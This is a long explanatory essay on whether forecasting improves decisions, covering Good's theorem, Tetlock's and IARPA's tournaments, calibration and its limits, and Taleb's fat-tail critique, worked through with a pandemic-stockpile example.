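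The theorem requires the decision-maker to know how far to rely on the source, but it does not require the source to be more accurate than the baseline. Choosing which probability to report under a proper score is itself a decision, so the theorem also implies that a ministry that updates correctly can expect its own probability to become at least as accurate as before. A defender of the accuracy condition could therefore still require the ministry's view after hearing the forecast to be more accurate than the baseline, but the forecast alone may be less accurate than either.

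### When more information makes decisions worse

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the assumptions behind its proof. Three of these assumptions often fail for real forecasts.

The most common failure is giving a forecast the wrong weight. Suppose the team reporting on the poultry strain is bluffing and would say 5% whatever the facts. The right figure is still 2%, but if the ministry believed the team, it would spend $3 billion to prevent $2 billion of expected harm. In the hospital example, the outside team was honest and well informed, but a ministry that gave its forecast 75% of the weight would still be worse off than if it had never heard from the team.

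The formula for the best weights needs the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between them, and estimates of these from a short record can be badly wrong. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple combinations that ignore the correlations often beat more refined attempts to estimate the best weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes the estimated weights competitive again. According to a review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), the best weights also change a great deal when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, as they do for a ministry that fears missing a pandemic. With catastrophes there are almost no past errors to learn from, so decision-makers have to set the weights largely by judgement.

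Information can also cost more than it is worth. The ministry should pay up to $500 million to learn about the strain, but nothing for a forecast that could not raise its estimate above 3%. When the stakes are as large as they are in a pandemic, the price of a forecast is rarely the obstacle. A $50,000 forecast would pay for itself if it had one chance in 40,000 of prompting a purchase worth $2 billion. Officials' time is harder to replace, and a forecast that draws their attention away from a better source could do harm even if it were free.

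Good's theorem is also about a single decision-maker. It can fail when many people hear the same forecast and care about what the others do. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want their actions to be close to both the facts and everyone else's actions. Each person has a private estimate and sees the same public forecast. One person's gain from staying close to the crowd is a loss to others, so the group benefits only when people's actions are closer to the facts.

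Suppose health officials in many countries are deciding how much vaccine to stockpile, and each cares three times as much about matching the others as about being right. Their private estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1, while the public forecast has an error variance of 8. Someone who cared only about being right would give the public forecast a weight of one-ninth. But because everyone sees it, it also helps the officials predict what the others will do, so they give it a weight of one-third. Their average squared error is then 1.33, compared with 1 if they ignored the public forecast and 0.89 if they gave it a weight of one-ninth. More generally, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* that people respond more strongly to public information when they want to match one another, and that this makes their combined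 behaviour more volatile.

This is a weak argument against publishing forecasts. If the public forecast in the example had a variance of less than 2, it would reduce the officials' average error despite their herding. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. He showed that people are better off with a public forecast than without one if it is as precise as their private estimates. Morris and Shin found that more public information always helps when people have no useful private information. Most officials facing an unfamiliar catastrophe are probably closer to that position.

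### Benefits other than accuracy

A forecast that is no more accurate than the alternative may still take less time or effort to produce. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, the best small teams of superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project beat the combined forecast of all its participants by about 10%. But an organisation may find it easier to gather an ordinary crowd than to identify the best forecasters, and the crowd would be accurate enough for many questions. In the Norwegian defence tournament, participants spent an average of 1.3 minutes on each question and the most accurate group spent 1.8, although according to the review these times probably don't include research.

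A less accurate forecast can also help by arriving sooner. Suppose an expert panel would need a year to establish for certain whether the poultry strain was spreading. If the danger is the same in every year of the decade, a stockpile bought after that year would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm instead of $5 billion. The panel's answer would therefore be worth a quarter of $1.5 billion, or $375 million. A forecasting team that answered today and was right 95% of the time would be worth $400 million, after allowing for needless purchases. If the team was right only 90% of the time, it would be worth $300 million, and the ministry should wait for the panel. Speed can thus make up for some loss of accuracy, as it can in Karger and colleagues' formula.

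Forecasts can also make disagreements explicit. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues this in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). People debating policy already assume that certain risks are large enough to matter, he says, but they rarely state the probability they are assuming. A published set of probabilities lets them say whether they are more or less worried than others, and why. In a tournament that Karger helped to run, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. Karger accepts that both figures may be wrong. But a government that would act only if the risk were above 3% would learn that the dispute matters to its decision, whereas one that would act at anything above 0.5% could do so without settling the dispute.

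Explicit forecasts can also show what people disagree about. In a later project, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But both groups gave about a 90% chance that very powerful AI would exist by then. The worried group also gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. Knowing this did not lead them to agree, and they expected even the most informative short-term question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

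Critics can fairly object that hardly anyone has measured these benefits. Karger himself says there is less evidence for the usefulness of crowd forecasts about geopolitics than for weather forecasts. Funders should take the objection seriously, because it is a good reason to doubt claims that forecasting has already improved many decisions. But it does not show that forecasts must be more accurate than other methods to improve decisions, since a cheaper or earlier forecast can do so without being more accurate.

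The benefits can also, in principle, be measured. A ministry could record what it would do before seeing a forecast and again afterwards, along with the forecast's cost and arrival date. Karger describes a nuclear risk project that goes part of the way by asking experts and superforecasters to estimate what would happen with and without particular government policies.

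## How forecasting compares with other methods

Researchers mostly compare forecasting with other methods by scoring them on the same questions. Forecasting has usually done well, but its advantage depends heavily on which method it is compared with, and most of the questions were about events that were neither very rare nor very far in the future.

### Experts and simple rules

The experts in Tetlock's tournaments of 1984 to 2003 made 82,361 political and economic forecasts. Goodwin and Wright report in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that the experts did worse than chance. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that they generally did no better than random guessing, but that a small group did a little better. Simple statistical rules were harder to beat than chance. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*,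 people were "frequently hard-pressed" to beat actuarial models, even in their own fields.

The study is mainly evidence about the methods that forecasting would replace. A ministry that relies on an adviser's hunch may be doing worse than if it used the base rate. But the study did not test forecasters chosen for their skill, so it cannot show that such forecasters would do better.

Expertise also helps more with some questions than with others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports that experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing cases where nuclear proliferation would occur from cases where it would not. This held over every forecast period, however many false alarms a user would accept. Experts had no consistent advantage in forecasting changes to national borders.

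### The American intelligence tournament

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015 for teams from universities and industry. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's advantage over a simple crowd average to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining forecasts.

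*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals' over four years and more than 400 questions. The rivals included IARPA's control group, other research teams, and a prediction market where intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded on the outcomes.

The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence professionals by about 30% comes from the comparison with the analysts on 139 questions in the tournament's third year. The project's best method had an average Brier score of about 0.15 and the analysts' market about 0.23, a difference of 34.7% when calculated from the unrounded scores. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found that the result depended heavily on how the project combined its forecasts.

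| Good Judgment Project method | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted combination | about 35% better |
| Prediction market | about the same |
| Simple average | notably worse |

The best combination gave more weight to people with good track records and then moved the result towards 0% or 100%. The last step corrects the average, which tends to be too cautious because each person usually has only part of the evidence. For example, squaring the odds raises a crowd's average of 70% to about 84%. If the event then happens, the Brier penalty is about 0.02 instead of 0.09. The analysts' market had no such adjustment, and few people traded on it.

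Leech and Yagudin identify other problems. The researchers chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several competitors were within 2% of it. The scoring rewarded the project's forecasters for overstating the chance of events that could happen before the deadline. If the event happened early, the question closed and their high forecasts determined most of their score. Otherwise, they could lower their forecasts and reduce the effect of the early mistake. The study also never tested a group made up only of superforecasters, contrary to the popular version of the claim.

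It is also unclear whether the market tested analysts within their expertise. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's post noted that analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

If forecasting is meant to replace another method, the source of its advantage matters less. An agency choosing between the market and the project's full method would have got better scores from the project, whether the advantage came from the people or the arithmetic. But the agency could also have applied the same arithmetic to its own analysts' forecasts. Leech and Yagudin found only one study, which was unpublished, that compared a combined forecast from skilled generalists with one from experts. The generalists' forecast was about 3% better.

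### Scoring an intelligence report

Policymakers mostly read analysts' reports, not market prices. To score such reports for accuracy, Stastny and Lehner turned statements from 41 high-quality reports on more than 30 regions into 99 questions (*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, 2018). For example, a statement to the effect that a country was at greater risk of widespread violence might become a question about whether two named groups would clash by a certain date, with at least 100 deaths in a week.

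Five experienced analysts, none of whom traded on the market, read the reports and stated the probability that each report implied. Most questions had two or three readers. Stastny and Lehner compared these probabilities with the market price on the day each reader answered.

On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than those implied by the reports. For example, if the market gave a 70% chance to an event that then happened, a typical report would have implied about 59%. Reading the reports also did not make readers' own forecasts more accurate on average.

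In *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel disputes this conclusion. Reports often have to meet a deadline and cannot be updated, while traders choose to take part and get regular feedback on their accuracy. Some of the market's advantage may therefore come from attracting analysts who enjoy forecasting. Mandel also found that, among the five readers who attributed forecasts to the reports, those who were better forecasters themselves attributed more accurate ones (a correlation of 0.98). The readers' average Brier scores for the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so it is hard to say how accurate the reports were.

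A vague report states no probability, so a policymaker has to infer one. Forecasts should therefore be compared with the report as its reader understands it. Agencies seldom measure how accurate those readings are. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates, so nobody can tell whether its well-known failures are typical.

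### Longer horizons, epidemics and AI

IARPA wanted questions that would soon have an answer, such as whether the Assad regime would fall or how far apart German and Spanish bond yields would move. It also chose events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The Norwegian defence tournament, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions, had a longer average horizon of 521 days, or about 17 months. That is still only about a seventh of the ministry's ten-year horizon.

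Gerding and colleagues scored COVID-19 forecasts made only two weeks ahead. The most accurate model's error score was 28% lower than the simple baseline model's, and the combined forecast of many teams scored 25% lower. But sophisticated models did not always beat the baseline, and another research team's model had an error score 67% higher.

AI models now compete with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models and superforecasters on the same questions, some taken from prediction markets and others about changes in figures such as economic statistics. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It projected from the trend that models would catch up in late 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 scores are a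 poor guide to which is more accurate now. If greater efficiency is enough for forecasts to improve decisions, a model could do so without being more accurate than superforecasters.

### Why rare events are harder

All this evidence comes from questions on which forecasters can soon find out whether they were right. Goodwin and Wright examine how each method performs when events are rare and have large consequences. Past cases of such events are few or out of date. Statistical models may underestimate how often extremes occur, experts may be wrong about what causes them, and people judge probabilities by how easily examples come to mind. A group may also be considering the wrong problem.

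Weather forecasters, who get frequent and detailed feedback, give well-calibrated probabilities. Goodwin and Wright doubt that experts can give reliable probabilities for nuclear accidents or new pandemics, because nobody gets such feedback on those events.

Forecasters can address this by breaking a rare event into more familiar steps. Suppose the ministry's team estimates a 25% chance that a dangerous strain spreads in poultry, a 40% chance that it then adapts to people, and a 50% chance that it then escapes containment. Multiplying these gives 5%. But the errors multiply too, so if each estimate is 1.5 times the true value, the correct figure is about 1.5%, below the ministry's threshold of 3%.

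In the Delphi method, panel members make forecasts anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the studies that Goodwin and Wright review, Delphi beat a simple combination of separate forecasts 12 times, lost twice and tied twice. Exchanging reasons seems to help more than exchanging numbers, although most panels exchange only numbers. Prediction markets also have a good record, but largely on questions with a few known outcomes, such as elections, and they can only cover catastrophes that someone has already thought of.

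Goodwin and Wright conclude that every forecasting method has serious weaknesses for rare events, and that organisations should protect themselves against surprises or do more to challenge their own thinking. Forecasts do have these weaknesses, but they can still meet the accuracy condition, which only requires them to be more accurate than other methods. A poorly calibrated forecast of a 5% chance of a pandemic may still be closer to the truth than a ministry's unexamined assumption that a pandemic will not happen.

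### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. In the version Goodwin and Wright describe, a group first lists trends and uncertainties that could affect its organisation and links them into clusters of cause and effect. It picks the two clusters that combine the greatest uncertainty with the greatest impact, and gives each two possible outcomes. The group combines these outcomes into four scenarios and develops each into a story. It then tests its options against all four.

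The health ministry might ask whether a poultry strain will spread between people and whether factories could make a vaccine within months. The possible answers give four scenarios, and a stockpile would be most useful in the one where the strain spreads and the factories are slow. If the ministry could not cope with that scenario, it might buy the stockpile or look for an option that also helps in the other three.

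The stories used in scenario planning can make people consider a danger they would otherwise ignore, but only if a participant thinks of it. Goodwin and Wright ran a scenario-planning exercise for a European bank a few months before the American sub-prime mortgage crisis. None of the directors identified the factors that would lead to the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to sub-prime borrowers. Planners sometimes invite outsiders with contrary views to avoid this problem, but it is impossible to know whether that would have helped the bank.

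### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with a set of possible plans. Analysts use a computer model to test how each plan would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a promising plan fails, change the plan or add new ones, and repeat. Decision-makers then choose among the remaining plans by comparing their tradeoffs. A robust plan does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

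Analysts commonly calculate the regret, or avoidable loss, of each plan in each future. Suppose the ministry worries that its stockpiled vaccine will not match the pandemic strain. It could spend $2 billion on a standby factory to make a vaccine that does match. That vaccine would arrive later and prevent $60 billion of the $100 billion of harm. The table shows the total cost in billions of dollars.

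| Plan | No pandemic | Pandemic, stockpile works | Pandemic, stockpile fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Stockpile | 3 | 3 | 103 | 61 |
| Standby factory | 2 | 42 | 42 | 39 |

A ministry that wanted to limit its largest regret would build the factory without estimating the chance of a pandemic. It would build the factory even if that chance were one in a million, as long as a pandemic was on its list of possible futures. Deciding which futures to list is partly a judgement about likelihood.

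Analysts can also estimate probabilities last, after the analysis has shown which ones matter. The factory has a lower average cost than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above 3.3%. If that chance is 5%, the stockpile is better than the factory only if the vaccine has more than an 80% chance of working. The ministry could now ask forecasters to estimate these two probabilities, and it would not need precise answers if the estimates were far from 3.3% and 80%.

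### Precaution

A precautionary approach starts with the kind of harm. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) focus on whether the harm can multiply and threaten a whole system. One infection can cause many more across a country, unlike a car crash. For risks that can spread this way, they would act early, while it takes little to do so, because the disaster could happen before better data arrives. They would relax only with evidence that the danger is absent.

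They limit this rule to systemic risks that multiply, because people can make "frivolous risk claims". For other risks, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may be enough.

Other protective measures need even less knowledge of what will go wrong. Goodwin and Wright suggest keeping spare capacity, spreading investments and choosing plans that an organisation can scale up or down. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research, explains that a disaster depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard. A village can strengthen its houses without knowing when the next earthquake will come, but it still has to decide whether the money would be better spent on something else, such as a clinic.

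### Comparing methods by their decisions

A set of four scenarios, a robust plan or a precautionary rule can't be given a Brier score, because none of them gives a probability to compare with the outcome. But they do lead to actions, which have downsides.

In the outbreak example, suppose an unprotected outbreak causes a loss of 100 and the health ministry can protect each of the 100 regions separately. A precautionary ministry protects all of them. Other ministries follow either Ada, who gives every region a 10% chance of an outbreak, or Ben, who gives 20 regions a 40% chance and the rest 2.5%.

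| Cost per protected region | Protect everywhere | Follow Ada | Follow Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

As with the choice between forecasters A and B, the choice between precaution and forecasting depends on the cost of protection. Precaution does exactly as well as the best forecaster when protection costs 2, so the ministry could skip forecasting. But if protection costs 20, precaution does worse than following even Ada.

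Almost no one has compared forecasting with other methods using real decisions. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether scenario planning improves companies' performance. It used questionnaires from 22 water firms and 25 IT consultancies, too few for even a tentative conclusion. Critics who ask which decisions forecasting has improved could ask the same about other methods. Catastrophes may never provide enough outcomes for a comparison, so it would have to use simulated disasters or smaller events of a similar kind.

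### What Taleb and Tetlock disagree about

Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme events, thinks that Tetlock's tournaments measure the wrong thing. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. This makes sense if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, because the average result is a 2.3% fall. Someone who forecast only the direction would usually be right but would lose money on average by betting on a rise.

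Taleb and Tetlock wrote about this difference together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), but they now disagree about what follows from it. Tetlock believes that their approaches complement each other, but Taleb denies this when losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total harm.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematics. Let P(x) be the probability that losses exceed x. A yes-or-no forecast gives this for one level, K, such as the chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people. The expected loss from events above that level is

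K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The first term is what the expected loss would be if every such event caused a loss of exactly K. The integral adds the harm beyond K. In many fat-tailed distributions, P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller tail index, α, means that extremes are more common. If α is above 1, the expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term. This multiple is 2 when α is 2, and almost 8 when α is 1.15. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

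Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from major pandemics over about 2,500 years and concluded that they were extremely fat-tailed. Taleb and his co-authors estimate that the tail exponent, α, is below 1. They argue that skill at forecasting P(K), the probability that losses exceed a threshold K, therefore gives no information about the expected harm, and that policymakers should study the shape of the tail using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

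In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and colleagues reply that IARPA wanted the tournaments to produce better answers to short-term geopolitical questions, not to estimate the risk of extreme events. Some of those questions might still give early warning of something worse. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. Governments cannot afford to guard against every imaginable threat, so they have to choose, and their choice assumes that some threats are likelier than others. If there were no way to dismiss improbable scenarios, anyone with a frightening enough one could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

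### Testing Taleb's objection

The average number of deaths in a pandemic cannot be infinite, because only about 8 billion people are alive. Taleb knows this but thinks such a remote limit makes little practical difference. Imposing the limit gives finite figures but does not answer most of his objection.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people, and α is 0.5. Multiplying 5% by a million gives 50,000 expected deaths, but including the tail up to 8 billion raises this to about 8.9 million. If the chance were only 4% but α were 0.4, the expected toll would be higher, at about 14.6 million. A ministry that looked only at the yes-or-no forecast could therefore misallocate its money.

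But if α stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected deaths, so the forecast contains useful information, contrary to Taleb's strongest claim. Forecasters can also answer questions about several levels of harm. In the example with α at 0.5, the answers would be:

| Deaths exceed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.16% |

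Someone who knew nothing about α could work out from these four answers that the expected toll was between 2.1 million and 17.5 million. With the first answer alone, it could be anywhere from 50,000 to 400 million. A ministry may need only a few yes-or-no forecasts to choose between doing nothing and buying a stockpile, although Taleb is right that it would take infinitely many to reproduce an open-ended loss exactly.

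However, most of the upper figure comes from the 0.16% estimate, and no tournament has shown that people can tell 0.16% from 0.016%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters gave very different chances of extinction, collected answers to questions of this sort but could not score them. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their methods may become less useful as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point this happens. They would ask for full probability distributions and use log scores if the aim were to measure the tail.

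Extreme value theory is also limited by a shortage of data. Goodwin and Wright explain that analysts must first decide what counts as extreme. A high threshold leaves few cases from which to estimate the tail of the distribution, while a lower one lets in ordinary events that may distort the estimate. Records of past plagues also include no engineered ones.

### Testing Tetlock's reply

Tetlock's point that every choice of protection assumes something about probability is hard to dispute, but the assumption can be imprecise. Someone who buys the $3 billion stockpile has to think that the chance of a pandemic is above 3%, but doesn't have to know whether it is 4% or 40%. If the distribution of harm has a fat tail, the worst pandemics may be so destructive that the stockpile prevents an average of $1 trillion in harm instead of $100 billion. The threshold then falls to 0.3%, so the base rate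 of 2% a decade is enough to justify buying the stockpile, and the forecasting team can add nothing to that decision.

Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in practice. It would for someone whose threshold for acting is 16%, but there may be no such person. Tetlock and colleagues use a more favourable example, asking what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change that large would cross many thresholds for acting.

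They estimate that superforecasters could catch half of all events while raising false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who caught half. Suppose that this skill carried over to an event with a base rate of 0.2% a year. By Stephenson's formula, acting on the superforecasters' warnings would be better than always or never acting if protection cost between about 0.12% and 0.6% of the loss. For ordinary forecasters, the range is only about 0.15% to 0.32%. Outside each group's range, a fixed rule would do better than following that group's warnings. The superforecasters' advantage is therefore substantial for some decisions and worthless for others, and nobody has tested whether it holds at such a low base rate.

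Taleb's restriction to systemic, multiplying risks partly addresses Tetlock's complaint about alarming stories, because it excludes most of them without estimating how likely they are. But it does not rank the ones that remain. A government might face ten threats that could all spread across the world and have enough money to guard against two. If the possible losses and the costs of protection are similar, it should choose the two most likely to happen. Extreme value theory can help by using the record of past large events to estimate probabilities. It is much less useful for judging whether this year's strain of poultry flu is more dangerous than last year's, so a ministry would still need somebody's judgement.

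## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

A government that needs a forecaster's judgement about this year's strain of poultry flu will probably ask whether their forecasts are calibrated. Calibration makes forecasts safe to use in one sense, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about influenza.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which measure calibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the events themselves. To calculate them, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let w be a group's share of all the forecasts, p its stated probability, and f the frequency with which its events happened. Let s be the base rate across all the groups. Then

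Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination, and the formula subtracts it because a lower Brier score is better. The third depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

Suppose a forecaster gives five regions an 80% chance of an outbreak and five others a 10% chance. Outbreaks occur in three regions in the first group and one in the second, so the observed frequencies are 60% and 20%, and the base rate across all ten is 40%.

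- The calibration error is half of (0.8 − 0.6)² plus half of (0.1 − 0.2)², or 0.025.
- Discrimination is half of (0.6 − 0.4)² plus half of (0.2 − 0.4)², or 0.04.
- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, which equals the average squared error of the ten forecasts. The same formula distinguishes between Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
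|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0675 |
| Cleo | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

Ada always states the base rate, so she has no calibration error, but a ministry that already knows the base rate learns nothing from her forecasts.

Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a Brier score of 0.25. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) includes a forecaster who says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.01 and tells people far more than the one who always says 50%.

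### Acting on the stated number

Calibration lets people act on a forecast without working out what its author's numbers mean. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a traveller who lands in a new city and hears the chance of rain. Locals may have learned how often it rains after a given forecast, but the traveller has not. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, a timid traveller can get out an umbrella whenever the chance is above 20%, and a hardier one can wait for 99%. Similarly, an organisation can leave forecasting to people who don't need to know the consequences of the decision, and the decision to people who don't need to know how the forecasting model works.

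Calibration guarantees that no relabelling of the forecasts would have reduced the losses of anyone who acted on them, whatever their threshold. Relabelling means applying a fixed rule such as "treat every 80% as 40%". Outbreaks occurred in 40% of the regions to which Ben gave 40%, so the best action for a 40% chance was also the best single action for that group. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the amount by which relabelling could have reduced a user's losses is exactly the forecaster's calibration error, measured by a score built from that user's decision.

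Cleo's users could have saved money this way. If an outbreak costs 100 and protecting a region costs 3, a ministry that acts on her stated figures protects all 100 regions, for 300. If it instead treated her 80% as 40% and her 5% as 2.5%, it would protect only 20 regions, for 60, and lose 200 to the two outbreaks in the other 80, for a total of 260. But Cleo's miscalibration harms only users with thresholds between 2.5% and 5% or between 40% and 80%. At a threshold of 20%, her figures lead to the same actions as Ben's.

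Users can take the right actions and still be wrong about the results. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) says that calibration guarantees "no surprises" as well as "no regrets". If protection costs 20, a ministry that follows Cleo spends 400 on protection and expects to lose another 400 to four outbreaks in the unprotected regions, but only two occur. The ministry has no reason to regret its choices, but it may have hired staff for outbreaks that never came.

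Both guarantees apply to the whole set of questions and may fail for part of it. Ada is calibrated over 100 regions, but suppose a ministry is responsible only for the 20 that Ben marks as dangerous. She gives each of these a 10% chance of an outbreak, but 40% of them have one. With a threshold of 20%, the ministry would protect none of them and lose 800, when protecting them all would have cost 400.

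### Known and unknown biases

People can also learn to correct for a miscalibrated forecast. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that for years used an old-fashioned statistical model that was not calibrated, and whose staff had learned to buy more than it forecast. When the retailer switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the staff adjusted.

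Suppose average demand for a product is 100 units and the old model forecasts 80. Staff who always add 25% to its forecast order 100. When the new model forecasts 100, they order 125, which is 25 too many.

The story comes from a footnote that gives no figures and does not name the company, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. But it describes a case where the accuracy condition fails on the replacement reading. Until the staff changed their habits, going back to the less accurate model would have improved their orders, because their rule for turning forecasts into orders suited that model's errors.

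A known bias is therefore manageable. Major weather agencies have based probability forecasts on ensembles since 1992, and *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reports that these ensembles are typically poorly calibrated. Statisticians developed methods to correct them, and experiments found that calibrated forecasts improved people's decisions and increased their trust.

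Nobody can correct a bias they don't know about. If the ministry knew that the team's pandemic forecasts were always double what they should be, it could halve the 5% to 2.5% and keep its money. If it knew only that the forecasts were off by a factor of two, the right figure could be 2.5% or 10%, and the ministry wouldn't know which way to correct. Biases can also change. Foster and Hart point out that a traveller who has worked out how to read one city's uncalibrated forecasts may find that the rule no longer works on the next visit. With pandemics, there are too few past cases to reveal the bias at all.

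### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides each day whether it rains. If the forecaster's method is predictable, the opponent can always prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent may know the odds of each forecast but not which one will come up. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

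Their 2011 survey outlines a proof. Suppose Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 1%, and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, knowing the other player's plan gives no advantage in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. So the forecaster must have a method that works just as well without the announcement.

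This proves that a method exists but does not identify one. Foster and Hart provide a simple one. The forecaster uses only certain probabilities, such as multiples of 10%, and for each one keeps a tally of the number of wet days that received that forecast minus the number the forecast implied.

Suppose the forecaster has said 30% on 20 days, and eight were wet instead of the expected six, so the tally for 30% is +2. The forecaster has also said 40% on 20 days, and five were wet instead of the expected eight, so the tally for 40% is −3. Today the forecaster picks at random, saying 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4, which balances the tallies because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. If it rains, the 30% tally moves further from zero if the forecaster said 30%, but the 40% tally moves closer to zero if the forecaster said 40%. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. On average these effects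 almost cancel, and they cancel more closely if the permitted forecasts are closer together. With steps of 10 percentage points, a variant of this method keeps the average gap between forecasts and frequencies to about five percentage points in the long run.

The forecaster does this without looking at the sky. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it improves the past record without predicting anything. They conclude that nobody should be surprised that superforecasters and election forecasters are well calibrated. They do not claim that these forecasters consciously use such a method, and they note that Brier scores measure more than calibration.

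Users of such a forecaster still do about as well in the long run as if they had known the base rate from the start, or better, because replacing all the calibrated forecasts with the base rate would not help. That would help a ministry with a poor baseline, but perhaps not one that already knows the base rate. The method also needs a steady supply of outcomes, so nobody could use it to forecast extinction. But someone could use it to build a calibrated record on everyday questions and then offer opinions about extinction.

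### Tests that the ignorant can pass

A stricter test might look for patterns that the forecaster missed. Foster and Vohra describe weather that always alternates between two wet days and two dry days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so anyone who checks the forecasts for the days that follow two dry ones will catch the mistake.

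Adding more checks does not solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that for any list of such checks that a computer could carry out, even an infinite one, an ignorant forecaster has a method that passes them all in the long run.

Sandroni proved a more general result the same year. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and anyone who states the true probabilities is very likely to pass. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can then pass with the same high probability. The proof again uses a game against Nature. If Nature announced its plan, the forecaster could pass by stating the true probabilities. A version of the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement. Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because someone who states the true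 probabilities is also very likely to pass a test chosen at random from such tests, so the same result applies.

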